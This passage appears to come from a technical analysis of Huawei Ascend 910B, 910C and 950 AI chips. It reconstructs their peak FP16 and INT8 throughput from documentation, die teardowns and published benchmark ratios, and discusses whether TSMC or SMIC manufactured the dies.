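**peak throughput = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × active cores × clock rate**

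The 8,704 figure is the sum of 8,192 matrix operations and 512 vector operations. Readers can check the matrix part in Huawei's *Tiling Policy Optimization for the Matmul Operator*, a guide to speeding up matrix multiplication on the Atlas A2 family, which includes the 910B. Its example chip has 20 cores, each with one Cube matrix unit and two vector units. Each Cube performs a 16×16×16 matrix multiplication per cycle in FP16, the same as in 2019.

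The other 512 operations come from the two vector units, at 256 each. To check this, we can use the 910B3's peak of 4.61 trillion 32-bit integer additions per second, reported in You and colleagues' paper on encrypted computing. With 40 vector units at 1.8 GHz, that is 64 additions per unit per cycle. Sixty-four 32-bit numbers take up 2,048 bits, enough for 128 FP16 numbers. A multiply-accumulate on each counts as two operations, for a total of 256. This assumes that integer additions and FP16 arithmetic both use the full width of the unit, as is usual in such designs.

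### An error in the documentation

With the formula in hand, CSET found a mistake in Huawei's documentation. The listed clock for the 910B3 was 1.65 GHz. The 910B4 had the same clock, the same 20 cores and the same design, yet Huawei gave the 910B3 a peak of 313 TFLOPS and the 910B4 only 280. Identical inputs cannot produce two different peaks. At 1.65 GHz the formula gives 287 TFLOPS:

20 cores × 8,704 operations per cycle × 1.65 billion cycles per second ≈ 287 TFLOPS

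CSET replaced the clock with 1.8 GHz, the rate of the neighbouring 910B2:

20 cores × 8,704 operations per cycle × 1.80 billion cycles per second ≈ 313 TFLOPS

CSET concluded that 1.65 GHz was an error. Keeping that clock speed and changing the number of cores could also make the documentation consistent. Twenty-two cores at 1.65 GHz would give 316 TFLOPS, within 1% of the stated peak.

The figures in You and colleagues support CSET's correction. Twenty cores at 1.8 GHz would give 4.608 trillion integer additions per second and 294.9 TFLOPS of FP16 matrix arithmetic, and the paper lists 4.61 and 295. With 22 cores at 1.65 GHz, the results would be 4.65 and 297. The team ran its software on a 910B3 but derived these peaks from Huawei's manuals, so they come from a second reading of the documentation rather than from measurements of the chip.

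Some documents list the 910B4's clock as 1.5 GHz and others as 1.65 GHz. The formula gives 261 TFLOPS at 1.5 GHz and 287 at 1.65 GHz, but Huawei reported 280. CSET reasonably chose 1.65 GHz because its result is closer, though it is still 2.6% above Huawei's figure. A clock of 1.61 GHz would match that figure. Huawei may have rounded the peak down, or both listed clocks may be wrong.

### How the vector units entered the count

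More surprisingly, CSET found that Huawei left the vector units out of its peak figure in 2019 but included them for the 910B.

The 910B3 alone would be weak evidence for this, because CSET adjusted its clock to make the numbers agree. The 910B2 offers a better test. The *TensorCast User Guide* from MindStudio, Huawei's set of development tools, describes a simulator that predicts how fast a neural network would run on hardware the user does not have. The simulator includes profiles of Atlas 800 A2 servers with 376T, 313T and 280T in their names, evidently the peak TFLOPS per chip. The last two match the 910B3 and 910B4, and CSET's 400 TFLOPS belongs to the 910B1, so 376 is most likely the 910B2.

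CSET lists the 910B2's clock speed as 1.8 GHz. Dividing 376 TFLOPS by that speed and by 8,704 operations per core per cycle gives 24.0 cores. Using 8,192 operations, which excludes the vector units, gives 25.5. The nearest whole numbers, 25 and 26, would give peaks of 369 and 383 TFLOPS, so the 376 TFLOPS figure almost certainly includes the vector units.

The two kinds of unit could already work in parallel on the 2019 chip, but CSET suggests that Huawei's original method left out the vector units because machine learning software could not use them directly on the first generation. Documentation indicates that the software can use them directly on the second.

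A hardware change also makes the new method easier to defend. According to Huawei's *--aicore_num*, a manual page about compiler settings, the Cube and the vector unit in a first-generation core share one scheduling unit, the circuit that issues instructions. In Atlas A2 chips, each has its own, so a program can give the Cube and the vector units separate streams of work.

### Testing CSET's split of the improvement

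The fastest first-generation chip has a stated peak of 320 TFLOPS, and the fastest 910B has 400. CSET attributed 40 of the 80 TFLOPS difference to a faster clock, 20 to the additional vector unit in each core, and 20 to Huawei counting vector operations, which it had left out of the 2019 figure. With those operations included, CSET wrote, the older chip's peak would have been 340 TFLOPS, so the real improvement was 60 TFLOPS.

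This split does not follow from CSET's own formula. The stated peaks imply clocks of about 1.22 GHz for the older chip, with 32 cores, and 1.84 GHz for the newer one, with 25. The following table starts with the older chip and makes one change at a time (the results use unrounded clocks):

| Change | Calculation | Peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: matrix units only | 32 × 8,192 × 1.22 GHz | 320 TFLOPS | |
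| Count the one vector unit per core | 32 × 8,448 × 1.22 GHz | 330 TFLOPS | +10 |
| Add the second vector unit | 32 × 8,704 × 1.22 GHz | 340 TFLOPS | +10 |
| Raise the clock | 32 × 8,704 × 1.84 GHz | 512 TFLOPS | +172 |
| Reduce the cores to 25 | 25 × 8,704 × 1.84 GHz | 400 TFLOPS | −112 |

The faster clock and the loss of seven cores have the largest effects, in opposite directions. Together they add 60 TFLOPS, not 40, and the two vector changes together add 20, not 20 each. The size of each effect varies with the order in which the changes are made, because each gain depends on the number of cores and their clock speed, but neither vector change adds more than about 15 TFLOPS in any order. Starting with 30 cores instead of 32 does not produce the 40/20/20 split either.

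CSET's error seems to begin with its figure of 340 TFLOPS for the older chip. That chip has one vector unit per core, so including it should give 330 TFLOPS. The formula gives 340 with 8,704 operations per cycle, which counts a second vector unit the older chip does not have. CSET then seems to have added another 20 TFLOPS for that second unit and attributed the remaining 40 to clock speed. This is a reconstruction from the published numbers, since CSET does not show how it reached the split.

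The correction doesn't change CSET's broader conclusion that the 910B has 1.2 times the performance of the first generation. Including the vector units each chip actually has, the 910B reaches 400 TFLOPS and the original 910 reaches 330, a ratio of 1.21. Excluding them from both gives 376 and 320, a ratio of 1.18. The correction does change the explanation for the gain. CSET described the two generations as having nearly identical throughput per cycle apart from differences in vector units and counting, which is true of a single core. For the whole chip, throughput per cycle fell by 17% even with the vector units added to the newer chip's total, so the gain came from a clock about 50% faster.

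CSET considered two possible explanations for the lower core count. Huawei could have disabled cores on a full-sized die or made a smaller die with fewer cores. To illustrate the second possibility, CSET calculated that removing six cores of 5.7 mm² each would shrink the 2019 die from 456 to 422 mm². A standard 300 mm wafer would then hold 131 dies instead of 120, a gain of 9%. CSET warned that the real design must differ, partly because Huawei used more space for the memory shared by all the cores, enlarging it from 32 to 192 megabytes. Documents list only the active cores, so they cannot show which explanation is correct, but the photographs of the silicon reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* can.

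### Two published peaks for the 910B3

The change in counting leaves the 910B3 with two peaks:

- With vector units: 20 × 8,704 × 1.8 GHz ≈ 313 TFLOPS
- Without vector units: 20 × 8,192 × 1.8 GHz ≈ 295 TFLOPS

Both figures have been published, and neither is a mistake. The larger appears in Huawei's documentation, in CSET's study and in the name of the MindStudio profile. You et al. list the smaller, 295 TFLOPS, together with 590 TOPS in INT8, because they were interested in the chip's matrix multiplication speed. The larger figure is always 6.25% above the smaller, whatever the clock or the number of cores, because 8,704 is 6.25% more than 8,192. When two published peaks for the same 910B model differ by that proportion, a difference in counting method is the first explanation to check.

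Counting only matrix units, the 910B3 has a dense FP16 peak of 295 TFLOPS, about 5% less than the 312 of Nvidia's A100. Huawei's figure of 313 makes the two chips look almost equal because it includes the vector units, whereas Nvidia's covers only the Tensor Cores. You et al. use matrix peaks for both chips when they give Nvidia's H100 card 2.56 times the INT8 peak of the 910B3. The FP16 ratio is also 2.56, but it would fall to 2.42 with Huawei's vector-inclusive figure.

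The choice of figure also affects comparisons between Huawei's own generations. The fastest first-generation chip peaks at 320 TFLOPS, so the 910B3 appears 2% slower at 313 TFLOPS and 8% slower at 295. The 295 figure gives the fair comparison because it excludes vector units, as the 320 does. The 6% difference between the two 910B3 figures could also determine whether a chip close to a legal limit on peak performance exceeds it.

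Including the vector units in the 313 TFLOPS peak also lowers measured utilisation. A matrix multiplication program that kept the Cubes busy in every cycle could reach no more than 94% of that peak. A tester who did not know this might spend a long time looking for the missing 6%.

### Reading core counts from CANN

The configuration files that list core counts are part of CANN, Huawei's software for programming Ascend chips. Tarasov and colleagues point out that Huawei offers ready-to-run compiler releases for download as part of CANN, so a researcher can look for the configuration files without owning a chip.

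The files are in a folder called platform_config, and Huawei's *图内AI Core和Vector Core全局核数配置*, a Chinese manual page on dividing cores among tasks, shows that their names follow the chip version. The sample in Huawei's manuals lists 24 Cubes, 48 vector units and 24 AI cores. According to Huawei's page on compiler settings, an AI core in the Atlas A2 family consists of one Cube and its group of vector units, and the number of AI cores normally equals the number of Cubes. The sample therefore describes 24 cores with two vector units each, rather than 96 separate cores, which fits the 24 cores calculated above for the 910B2. The match is only suggestive, because the page with the sample covers both the A2 family and the later A3 family and doesn't link the sample to a particular chip.

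The ratio of vector units to Cubes also needs checking before anyone applies CSET's formula to another chip. A second sample on the same page, for other Ascend products, lists 10 AI cores and 8 vector cores. The figure of 8,704 is based on two vector units per core, so it would give a wrong peak for those products.

Huawei's source code defines separate clock-rate fields for the Cube and vector units, and a researcher can look for their values in an installed copy of the software. CSET's formula uses one clock for both. If the vector units ran more slowly, the error would be small, because they supply only about 6% of the total peak. A vector clock 10% below the Cube's would lower the peak by 0.6%.

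### What the files cannot prove

A configuration file gives the maximum number of cores that software can use. This number excludes any cores Huawei has disabled, so it does not show how many cores are on the silicon or whether Huawei disabled any because of defects.

The file also does not show how many cores a given program uses, which Huawei warns may be fewer than the configured maximum. In an example from the matrix multiplication guide, a program first ran on 4 of the chip's 20 cores. Extending it to all 20 cut the run time from 12,045 to 2,532 microseconds, making it 4.75 times as fast. This is close to the ideal factor of five, so the example also provides a rough check on the core count, because the program could not have sped up that much if several of the 20 cores had been missing.

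A chip may not run at its listed clock speed. MindStudio's *Profile Data File Reference* describes a display in Huawei's profiling software that tracks changes in the AI cores' frequency while a task runs. Anyone with access to a chip can use the display to check whether the cores hold their listed clock under load.

A measured run time can also test the clock speed. The multiplication in Huawei's guide is of a 4,096×4,096 matrix by a 4,096×5,120 matrix. On 20 cores that each perform 4,096 multiply-accumulates per cycle, it needs at least 1,048,576 cycles, which take 583 microseconds at 1.8 GHz or 636 at 1.65 GHz. A complete run in less than 636 microseconds on a 910B3 would therefore rule out 1.65 GHz without relying on Huawei's stated peak.

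The chip itself can be hard to identify. Huawei's manuals usually refer to product families such as "Atlas A2 training products", so a researcher needs a list like Huawei's *Ascend Product Models* to find out which cards and servers belong to each. One family can include several bins, and even a family and a peak figure together may not identify a single product. For example, the MindStudio simulator has 280T profiles for the A2 family with both 32 and 64 gigabytes of memory, while CSET lists only 32 gigabytes for the 910B4.

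Huawei also revises its documentation. CSET found that one version listed 25 cores for the 910B1 and another listed 24. For a model of the later 910C, the listed count fell from 50 to 24. CSET could not find a peak figure from Huawei for the 24-core 910B1. If the clock speed stayed the same, losing one core would reduce the peak from 400 to 384 TFLOPS. The improvement over the first generation's stated 320 TFLOPS would then be 64 TFLOPS instead of 80.

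## Ascend 910B and 910C teardowns: what opening the chips settled

Huawei's documents don't specify whether the 910B was built with fewer cores than the first Ascend 910 or only has fewer switched on. Opening the package can show which is true. It can also reveal which company manufactured the chip, because each factory's transistors have slightly different dimensions.

### How a teardown works

A lab usually starts with X-rays, which show the outlines of the dies and memory stacks without damaging the package. It then removes the metal lid that spreads the heat and measures the dies underneath.

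A photograph from above can miss a die stacked beneath another. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes images of a Huawei phone processor with two stacked dies, one for computing and one for memory. Each is 11.13 by 10.84 mm, so measuring only the upper die would miss half the silicon. A cut through the package or a three-dimensional X-ray scan would reveal both.

Layers of metal wiring cover the transistors, so the lab polishes or etches these layers away and photographs the die under a microscope. Identical cores then appear as identical blocks, which an analyst can count and measure. Markings on the silicon help identify the design. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies the first-generation processor as Hi1980-RTCV100 and lists memory interfaces and matrix units among its blocks.

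To identify the factory, the lab cuts a very thin slice through the transistors and examines it with an electron microscope. The best public example is a teardown of the Kirin 9030, another Huawei phone chip, at SemiAnalysis's laboratory in Oregon. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared it with a chip that TSMC made on N6, a later version of its 7 nm process. They measured the height of the standard cell (the small block of transistors that designers repeat to build logic) and the spacing between transistor gates. They also stated how far SMIC's newest process, N+3, had shrunk from the previous one, N+2, which gives the N+2 gate spacing below:

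| Process | Cell height | Gate spacing |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6, high-density cells | 240 nm | 57 nm |
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm |

The differences are only a few nanometres, and no single one is enough to identify the manufacturer. TSMC also offers larger, faster cells, so a TSMC chip need not have a cell height of 240 nm. SMIC's N+3 also has the same gate spacing as TSMC's N6. Analysts therefore compare several features at once, including the position of the electrical contact, which is directly above the active part of the transistor in N+3 but to one side in N6. Ahmad and Wagner warned that their smallest measurements came from a handful of cuts and were approximate.

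### How many cores are on a 910B

The die photographs of the 910B came from an analyst who publishes as Kurnalsalts. According to Tom's Hardware, the compute die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 666 mm², and appears to have 25 cores. The first Ascend 910's compute die was 456 mm² and had 32 cores.

The photographs show fewer cores on a die that is 46% larger. This rules out both explanations CSET had suggested (a die with all 32 cores, some disabled, or a smaller die), at least in their simple form. Tom's Hardware thought the most likely reason for the extra area was that SMIC's process packs transistors less densely than TSMC's. Some of it must also come from the larger shared memory and the second vector unit in each core.

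If the die has exactly 25 cores, the 25-core version of the 910B1 has no spares, so a single faulty core disqualifies a die. That would explain why Huawei later cut the 910B1 to 24 cores. If each core had a 97% chance of working, for example, 47% of dies would have all 25 cores working, 83% would have at least 24, and nearly all would have at least 20.

The number of visible cores is still only an upper limit on the number a buyer gets. To see how much this matters, imagine a die with 32 visible cores, which Huawei sells with 25, 24 or 20 of them active. At 1.8 GHz and 8,704 operations per cycle per core, an analyst who counted every visible core would calculate a peak of 501 TFLOPS. The last column shows the smaller error for a die with 25 visible cores:

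| Active cores | True peak | Error if 32 are visible | Error if 25 are visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 392 TFLOPS | 28% too high | none |
| 24 | 376 TFLOPS | 33% too high | 4% too high |
| 20 | 313 TFLOPS | 60% too high | 25% too high |

A die photograph shows neither the clock rate nor the operations per cycle. Kurnalsalts believed that the 910B had a new type of core, but Tom's Hardware could not tell from the images what the new cores did better. Ahmad and Wagner found that the smallest processor cores in the Kirin 9030 did 14% more integer work per cycle than their predecessors, yet the image showed no change in their architecture. A rated clock can also overstate the speed that a core can sustain. In tests, two of the Kirin 9030's three types of processor core failed to hold their maximum rated frequency.

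An image of the die shows its area, the number of cores physically present and the number of memory interfaces, which is useful for the 910C. It does not show which number formats a matrix unit supports, or whether the vendor includes vector operations in the advertised peak.

### One compute die or two

Early reports described the 910C as having one compute die. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* referred to a single "main compute SoC" (system on a chip) with about 53 billion transistors.

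Tom's Hardware later wrote "We were wrong" and explained the mistake. Its journalists had seen an image of one compute die with circuits along the edge for connecting it to another die. They assumed that the 910C had the same layout as the first Ascend 910, which has one compute die connected to an input-output die. SemiAnalysis then reported that the 910C package holds two compute dies and eight memory stacks, with no separate input-output die. The image was probably genuine, but it could not show how many compute dies were in the package. Anyone who calculated the 910C's peak from the one compute die in the image would have got half the true figure.

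The memory specifications could have exposed the error earlier. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second. CSET found that most 910B models have 64 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes per second, from four stacks. The 910C's figures are exactly double, as they would be if Huawei had put two 910B dies in one package, each with its own four stacks. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the investment bank Mizuho also described the 910C as two 910B chips.

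The second die also helps explain why Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the fastest 910C and later 24. The first figure may count both dies in the package, at 25 cores each, and the second only one die. If so, the finished chip has 48 active cores and Huawei removed only two. This explanation is simpler than CSET's, which concluded that Huawei had planned to double the 910B's performance and then cut the 910C back to match it, perhaps because of manufacturing problems.

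### TSMC or SMIC

Until October 2024, most analysts thought SMIC made the 910B, because US sanctions had cut Huawei off from TSMC. CSET said the chip used SMIC's N+2 process, and Tom's Hardware's article on the die photographs said it used the older N+1, but neither had measured the transistors.

TechInsights opened a 910B and released its findings on 9 October 2024, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. The press reported them two weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cited anonymous sources who said TechInsights had taken apart "at least one" accelerator and found a 910B chip made by TSMC. A source quoted by The Japan Times (2024) described the TSMC part only as one chip in a multi-chip system. That wording left some doubt, because a package can contain dies from more than one factory.

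heise online's *Surprise* set out three possible explanations at the time. Huawei might have been using chips it had stockpiled by 2020, TSMC might still have been supplying Huawei directly or through other companies, or SMIC might have copied TSMC's process more exactly than expected.

The copying theory had some basis, since TechInsights had itself found similarities between TSMC's and SMIC's 7 nm processes, as eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights* reported. But the firm had also identified SMIC as the maker of an earlier Huawei phone chip, so it could evidently tell the processes apart. The stockpile theory was less plausible because of the quantities involved. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* doubted that an old stock could supply more than half a million processors in 2024 alone. Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not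 exist.

The evidence soon pointed to the Chinese chip designer Sophgo as an intermediary. TweakTown, citing Reuters, reported that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's product, and that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers this way.

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. In October the firm said it had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in "multiple samples", according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TSMC had made the compute dies, and the memory was HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory. A repost of Bloomberg's article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts were in two different samples. TechInsights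 must have opened at least two 910Cs, then, but the press reports give no exact number.

Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports that TSMC replied that the die in the 910C was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer one. This fits the description of the 910C as two 910B dies in one package.

### Why a few samples cannot settle it

These findings prove only that TSMC made the dies in at least some 910Bs and 910Cs. SemiAnalysis wrote in April 2025 that every 910B and 910C acquired by the US government, TechInsights and others had TSMC dies, but did not say how many chips they had acquired.

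The number of chips opened matters because a small sample can miss SMIC dies. If SMIC made the dies for a third of all 910Cs, three chips chosen at random would all contain TSMC dies 30% of the time. If SMIC's share were a quarter, ten random chips would all contain TSMC dies about 6% of the time. Real samples are less informative than random ones, because a lab may buy several chips from the same dealer or production batch.

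Production estimates show why the early samples might all come from TSMC even if SMIC was also producing dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put Huawei's TSMC stock at more than 2.9 million dies. It estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies and every other chip has one, so the 2024 shipments need between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies and the 2025 shipments need about 1.46 million. The TSMC stock could have covered the total of at most about 2.2 million, not counting losses in assembly.

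Patel and colleagues nevertheless counted dies from both companies in these shipments. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected a memory shortage to keep Huawei from assembling them all. Mizuho also treated SMIC as the 910C's manufacturer and estimated its yield at only about 30%. No public teardown has confirmed a SMIC die in either chip, so the evidence for SMIC dies is limited to estimates of its capacity and industry reports.

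The assembly date of a sample therefore also matters. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. A 910C assembled after that would be more likely to contain SMIC dies than one from early 2025, even though both packages carry the same name.

The two versions may differ in ways that affect the peak specification. Each factory has its own design rules, so Huawei cannot send SMIC the exact layout it used at TSMC, and the SMIC die may have a different area and possibly a different number of spare cores. It may also need more power to reach the same clock rate. Huawei can still sell both under one specification by setting the same core count and clock, but someone who tests a TSMC sample cannot assume that a SMIC chip would hold its clock equally well. Even the count of 25 cores may not apply to both versions, because nobody has publicly established who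 made the die it came from.

Memory varies between samples of the same product. TechInsights found Samsung memory in one 910C and SK Hynix memory in another, so opening only one of them would have missed a supplier. Ahmad and Wagner also found both Samsung and Chinese memory in phones of a single model.

### The Ascend 950

No lab appears to have published a teardown of the Ascend 950, which Huawei began to mass-produce in early 2026. Outsiders' knowledge of its construction comes from a purported photograph of the package and tests on working chips.

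Epoch AI, a research group, interpreted the photograph as showing two compute dies in the centre, with what look like input-output dies on either side. It estimated each compute die at about 400 mm², compared with about 665 mm² in the 910C. Yield is a likely reason for the smaller dies, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If Mizuho's 30% yield applied to a single 665 mm² die, and defects were spread evenly, a 400 mm² die from the same process would yield about 49%.

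Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, found the two dies without opening the chip. They had each core of a 950PR, one of the 950's two variants, read a long chain of memory addresses, each available only after the previous read had finished. They timed the reads at each point in the chain. The cores' timings fell into two groups, which matched the two dies.

Another of their tests revealed the number of active cores, which a photograph cannot show. They ran more and more copies of a small task at once. The time per read rose gradually to 182 nanoseconds at 56 copies, then jumped to 391 at 64, as expected if the extra copies had to wait for a second turn. The chip therefore had 56 active vector units, two for each of its 28 matrix units.

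Timing tests can't identify the factory, and published views on the 950 conflict. Epoch AI says its compute dies are made on SMIC's N+3 process. But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded from the Kirin 9030 that N+3 is good enough for phone chips but would have yields too low for large data-centre chips. The 950's smaller dies make Epoch AI's view more plausible. A cross-section would show which process SMIC used for a particular sample, since N+3 cells are 228 nm high and N+2 cells are 252 nm high.

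## Ascend 910C: working back to the peak from published measurements

Teardowns showed that the 910C contains two 910B compute dies but could not show its clock rate. Published performance tests can help, because testers often report utilisation, which is calculated from a peak. The main source for the 910C is *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a June 2025 paper in which engineers from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow describe running the language model DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's 384-chip system.

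The first version of the paper lists the 910C's peak dense FP16 or BF16 throughput as 376 TFLOPS per die and 752 TFLOPS per package, and its peak INT8 throughput as 1,504 TOPS per package. The performance tables in a later version give only speeds, ratios and percentages, so a reader of those tables has to calculate the peak from them. The 910C is a good test of this method because the result can be checked against the first version.

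### What the 376 TFLOPS contains

The paper lists 24 matrix cores and 48 vector cores per die but no clock rate. The core count and peak per die both match the 910B2. Judging by these figures, a 910C is two 910B2s running at 1.8 GHz, and its peak includes the vector units. The matrix units alone would give 354 TFLOPS per die, or 708 per package.

The engineers' software supports the count of 24 matrix cores. While the model generates a reply, they assign 16 matrix cores and 32 vector cores to one stream of work, and 8 matrix cores and 16 vector cores to another, for a total of 24 and 48. This is better evidence than a specification list because the engineers had to run programs on those cores.

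The paper's statement that each die "sustains" about 376 TFLOPS could mislead readers into thinking this speed was measured. The speeds in the paper's own tests are all well below the corresponding peaks.

### Dividing speed by efficiency

To compare their system with Nvidia's, the engineers divided each chip's speed by its peak. They measured speed in tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). The tables give both the speed and the resulting ratio, so dividing the first by the second returns the peak. When reading prompts, the 910C processed 5,655 tokens per second, or 3.76 per TFLOPS:

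5,655 ÷ 3.76 ≈ 1,504

The same division works on the other rows. The last column shows how much the result could vary because the ratios are given to only two decimal places.

| Chip and task | Tokens per second | Per TFLOPS | Implied peak | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C, reading prompts | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,504 | 1,502–1,506 |
| 910C, reading prompts, ideal load | 6,688 | 4.45 | 1,503 | 1,501–1,505 |
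| 910C, writing replies | 1,943 | 1.29 | 1,506 | 1,500–1,512 |
| H100, reading prompts | 6,288 | 3.18 | 1,977 | 1,974–1,980 |
| H100, reading prompts, ideal load | 7,417 | 3.75 | 1,978 | 1,975–1,981 |
| H100, writing replies | 2,172 | 1.10 | 1,975 | 1,966–1,984 |

The H100 rows support the method, since all three of their ranges include 1,979 TFLOPS, the chip's dense FP8 peak, which is twice its FP16 peak of 989. The tables also have four rows for Nvidia's H800, and 1,979 lies within the rounding range of each. For the 910C, the three ranges overlap only between 1,502 and 1,505 TFLOPS, a spread of 0.2%.

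Two labels in these tables are easy to misread. The ratio is "per TFLOPS", but the 910C ran the model mostly in INT8, so 1,504 is an integer peak, twice the chip's FP16 peak. The speeds are per "NPU" (neural processing unit), which in this paper means the whole package, since 160 NPUs contain 320 dies.

### Recovering the peak from matrix multiplications

A table of INT8 matrix multiplications offers another route. It gives the matrix sizes, the rate at which data moved to and from memory, and the utilisation of one die. The peak follows from the last two if the number of operations per byte is known:

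**peak = bytes per second × operations per byte ÷ utilisation**

Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes MNK multiply-accumulates, or 2MNK operations. The inputs are INT8, which takes one byte per number, and the output is BF16, which takes two. If the chip reads each input once and writes the output once, it moves MK + KN + 2MN bytes.

Take the row with M = 7,168, N = 4,096 and K = 8,192. The multiplication needs 481 billion operations and moves 151 million bytes, which is 3,186 operations per byte. At 195 gigabytes per second, the die performs 621 trillion operations per second. The table puts its utilisation at 82.7%, so the peak is 621 ÷ 0.827, or 751 TOPS. All six rows give nearly the same answer:

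| M × N × K | Groups | Operations per byte | Gigabytes per second | Utilisation | Implied INT8 peak per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,168 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 4 | 2,294 | 260 | 79.4% | 751 TOPS |
| 2,048 × 7,168 × 4,096 | 4 | 1,792 | 325 | 77.4% | 752 TOPS |
| 7,168 × 4,096 × 8,192 | 4 | 3,186 | 195 | 82.7% | 751 TOPS |
| 2,048 × 7,168 × 8,192 | 4 | 2,294 | 266 | 81.1% | 752 TOPS |
| 7,168 × 4,096 × 4,096 | 8 | 2,294 | 261 | 79.6% | 752 TOPS |
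| 2,048 × 7,168 × 4,096 | 8 | 1,792 | 327 | 77.9% | 752 TOPS |

(A group is one of several multiplications that the chip runs as a batch. The number of groups drops out of the calculation if the listed sizes apply to each group.)

The calculation assumes that each matrix crosses the memory connection once, and the agreement between the rows supports that assumption. *Ascend to Science* uses a different convention, in which the chip reads the output matrix before overwriting it. With that convention, the six rows would give peaks between 481 and 588 TOPS. One die cannot have six different peaks, so Huawei's engineers must have counted each matrix once.

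Doubling 752 TOPS per die gives 1,504 per package, the same result as the first method. Deriving an FP16 peak requires assuming that the chip runs FP16 at half its INT8 rate, as the matrix unit of the first Ascend 910 did. This gives 376 TFLOPS per die and 752 per package. The first version of the paper confirms the assumption with a test of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. The test reached 246 TFLOPS in 16-bit formats at 65.4% utilisation, which implies a peak of 376 TFLOPS per die (246 ÷ 0.654).

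The INT8 figure must also include the vector units, since 24 matrix units at 1.8 GHz would supply only 708 TOPS. Huawei evidently doubled the whole FP16 figure, including the vector units' contribution. If the vector units do not run INT8 at twice their FP16 rate, the correct sum would be 730 TOPS, 3% lower than Huawei's figure.

### What the recovered figure proves

Both methods recover the peak that Huawei's engineers used as the denominator, but neither measures the chip itself. The "ideal load" rows show this, because their speeds are projections of what the systems would do if the work were spread perfectly evenly. No chip produced 6,688 tokens per second in that test, yet dividing that figure by the ratio still gives the peak.

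The matrix table has the same limitation, though it is harder to see. A chip usually fetches some numbers from memory more than once, and how many depends on the shape of the matrices. The memory traffic in the table is within about 0.2% of the theoretical minimum in all six rows, so the engineers probably calculated it by dividing the matrix sizes by the run time. The utilisation figure also depends on the run time, which cancels out when an analyst combines the two. A slower chip would therefore have given the same 752 TOPS.

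Working back to the peak is still useful because it shows which precision Huawei used, whether the figure was per die or per package, and that its engineers used the peak consistently. They probably calculated it from 24 cores and a clock of 1.8 GHz.

Huawei had some reason to prefer a low peak figure in this paper, because a lower peak makes the chip look more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* quotes a Huawei scientist as saying that the company published the paper to build confidence in using Chinese chips to outperform Nvidia's. But the choice of figure made little difference. If the 910C's BF16 peak were the 780 TFLOPS that Tom's Hardware reported, its INT8 peak would be 1,560 TOPS, and the first ratio in the table would fall from 3.76 to 3.63, still well above the H100's 3.18. The ranking would reverse only if the 910C's INT8 peak were above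 1,778 TOPS.

### An independent measurement

People outside Huawei have to time a chip to learn about the silicon itself. A team at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, did this for *Ascend to Science*, published in July 2026. They warmed up each chip, ran a range of scientific calculations on the 910B and 910C, and averaged at least three runs. In FP16 matrix multiplication, one 910C die reached about 324 TFLOPS, and a 910B reached 259.

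The team reported the 910C result as 85.5% of a peak of 378.9 TFLOPS per die. At first sight this peak agrees with Huawei's 376, since the two differ by less than 1%. But the team's table lists 25 matrix cores per die, not 24, and its figure is exactly what 25 matrix units would give at 1.85 GHz with no vector units:

25 cores × 8,192 operations per cycle × 1.85 billion cycles per second ≈ 378.9 TFLOPS

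Huawei's figure is 354 TFLOPS when only the matrix units are counted, so the real disagreement is 7%. The vector units happen to contribute nearly the same amount, which hides the disagreement. Both core counts could be right if the laboratory's chip came from a different bin than the chips in Huawei's system.

The measurement cannot decide between these peaks:

| Assumed FP16 peak per die | Basis | Utilisation at 324 TFLOPS |
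|---|---|---|
| 354 TFLOPS | 24 matrix units at 1.8 GHz | 92% |
| 369 TFLOPS | 25 matrix units at 1.8 GHz | 88% |
| 376 TFLOPS | Huawei's figure, with vector units | 86% |
| 378.9 TFLOPS | 25 matrix units at 1.85 GHz | 86% |
| 390 TFLOPS | Half of the 780 in Tom's Hardware | 83% |

All of these utilisations are plausible for well-written software. On Nvidia's A100, Luo and colleagues measured more than 95% of the published peak.

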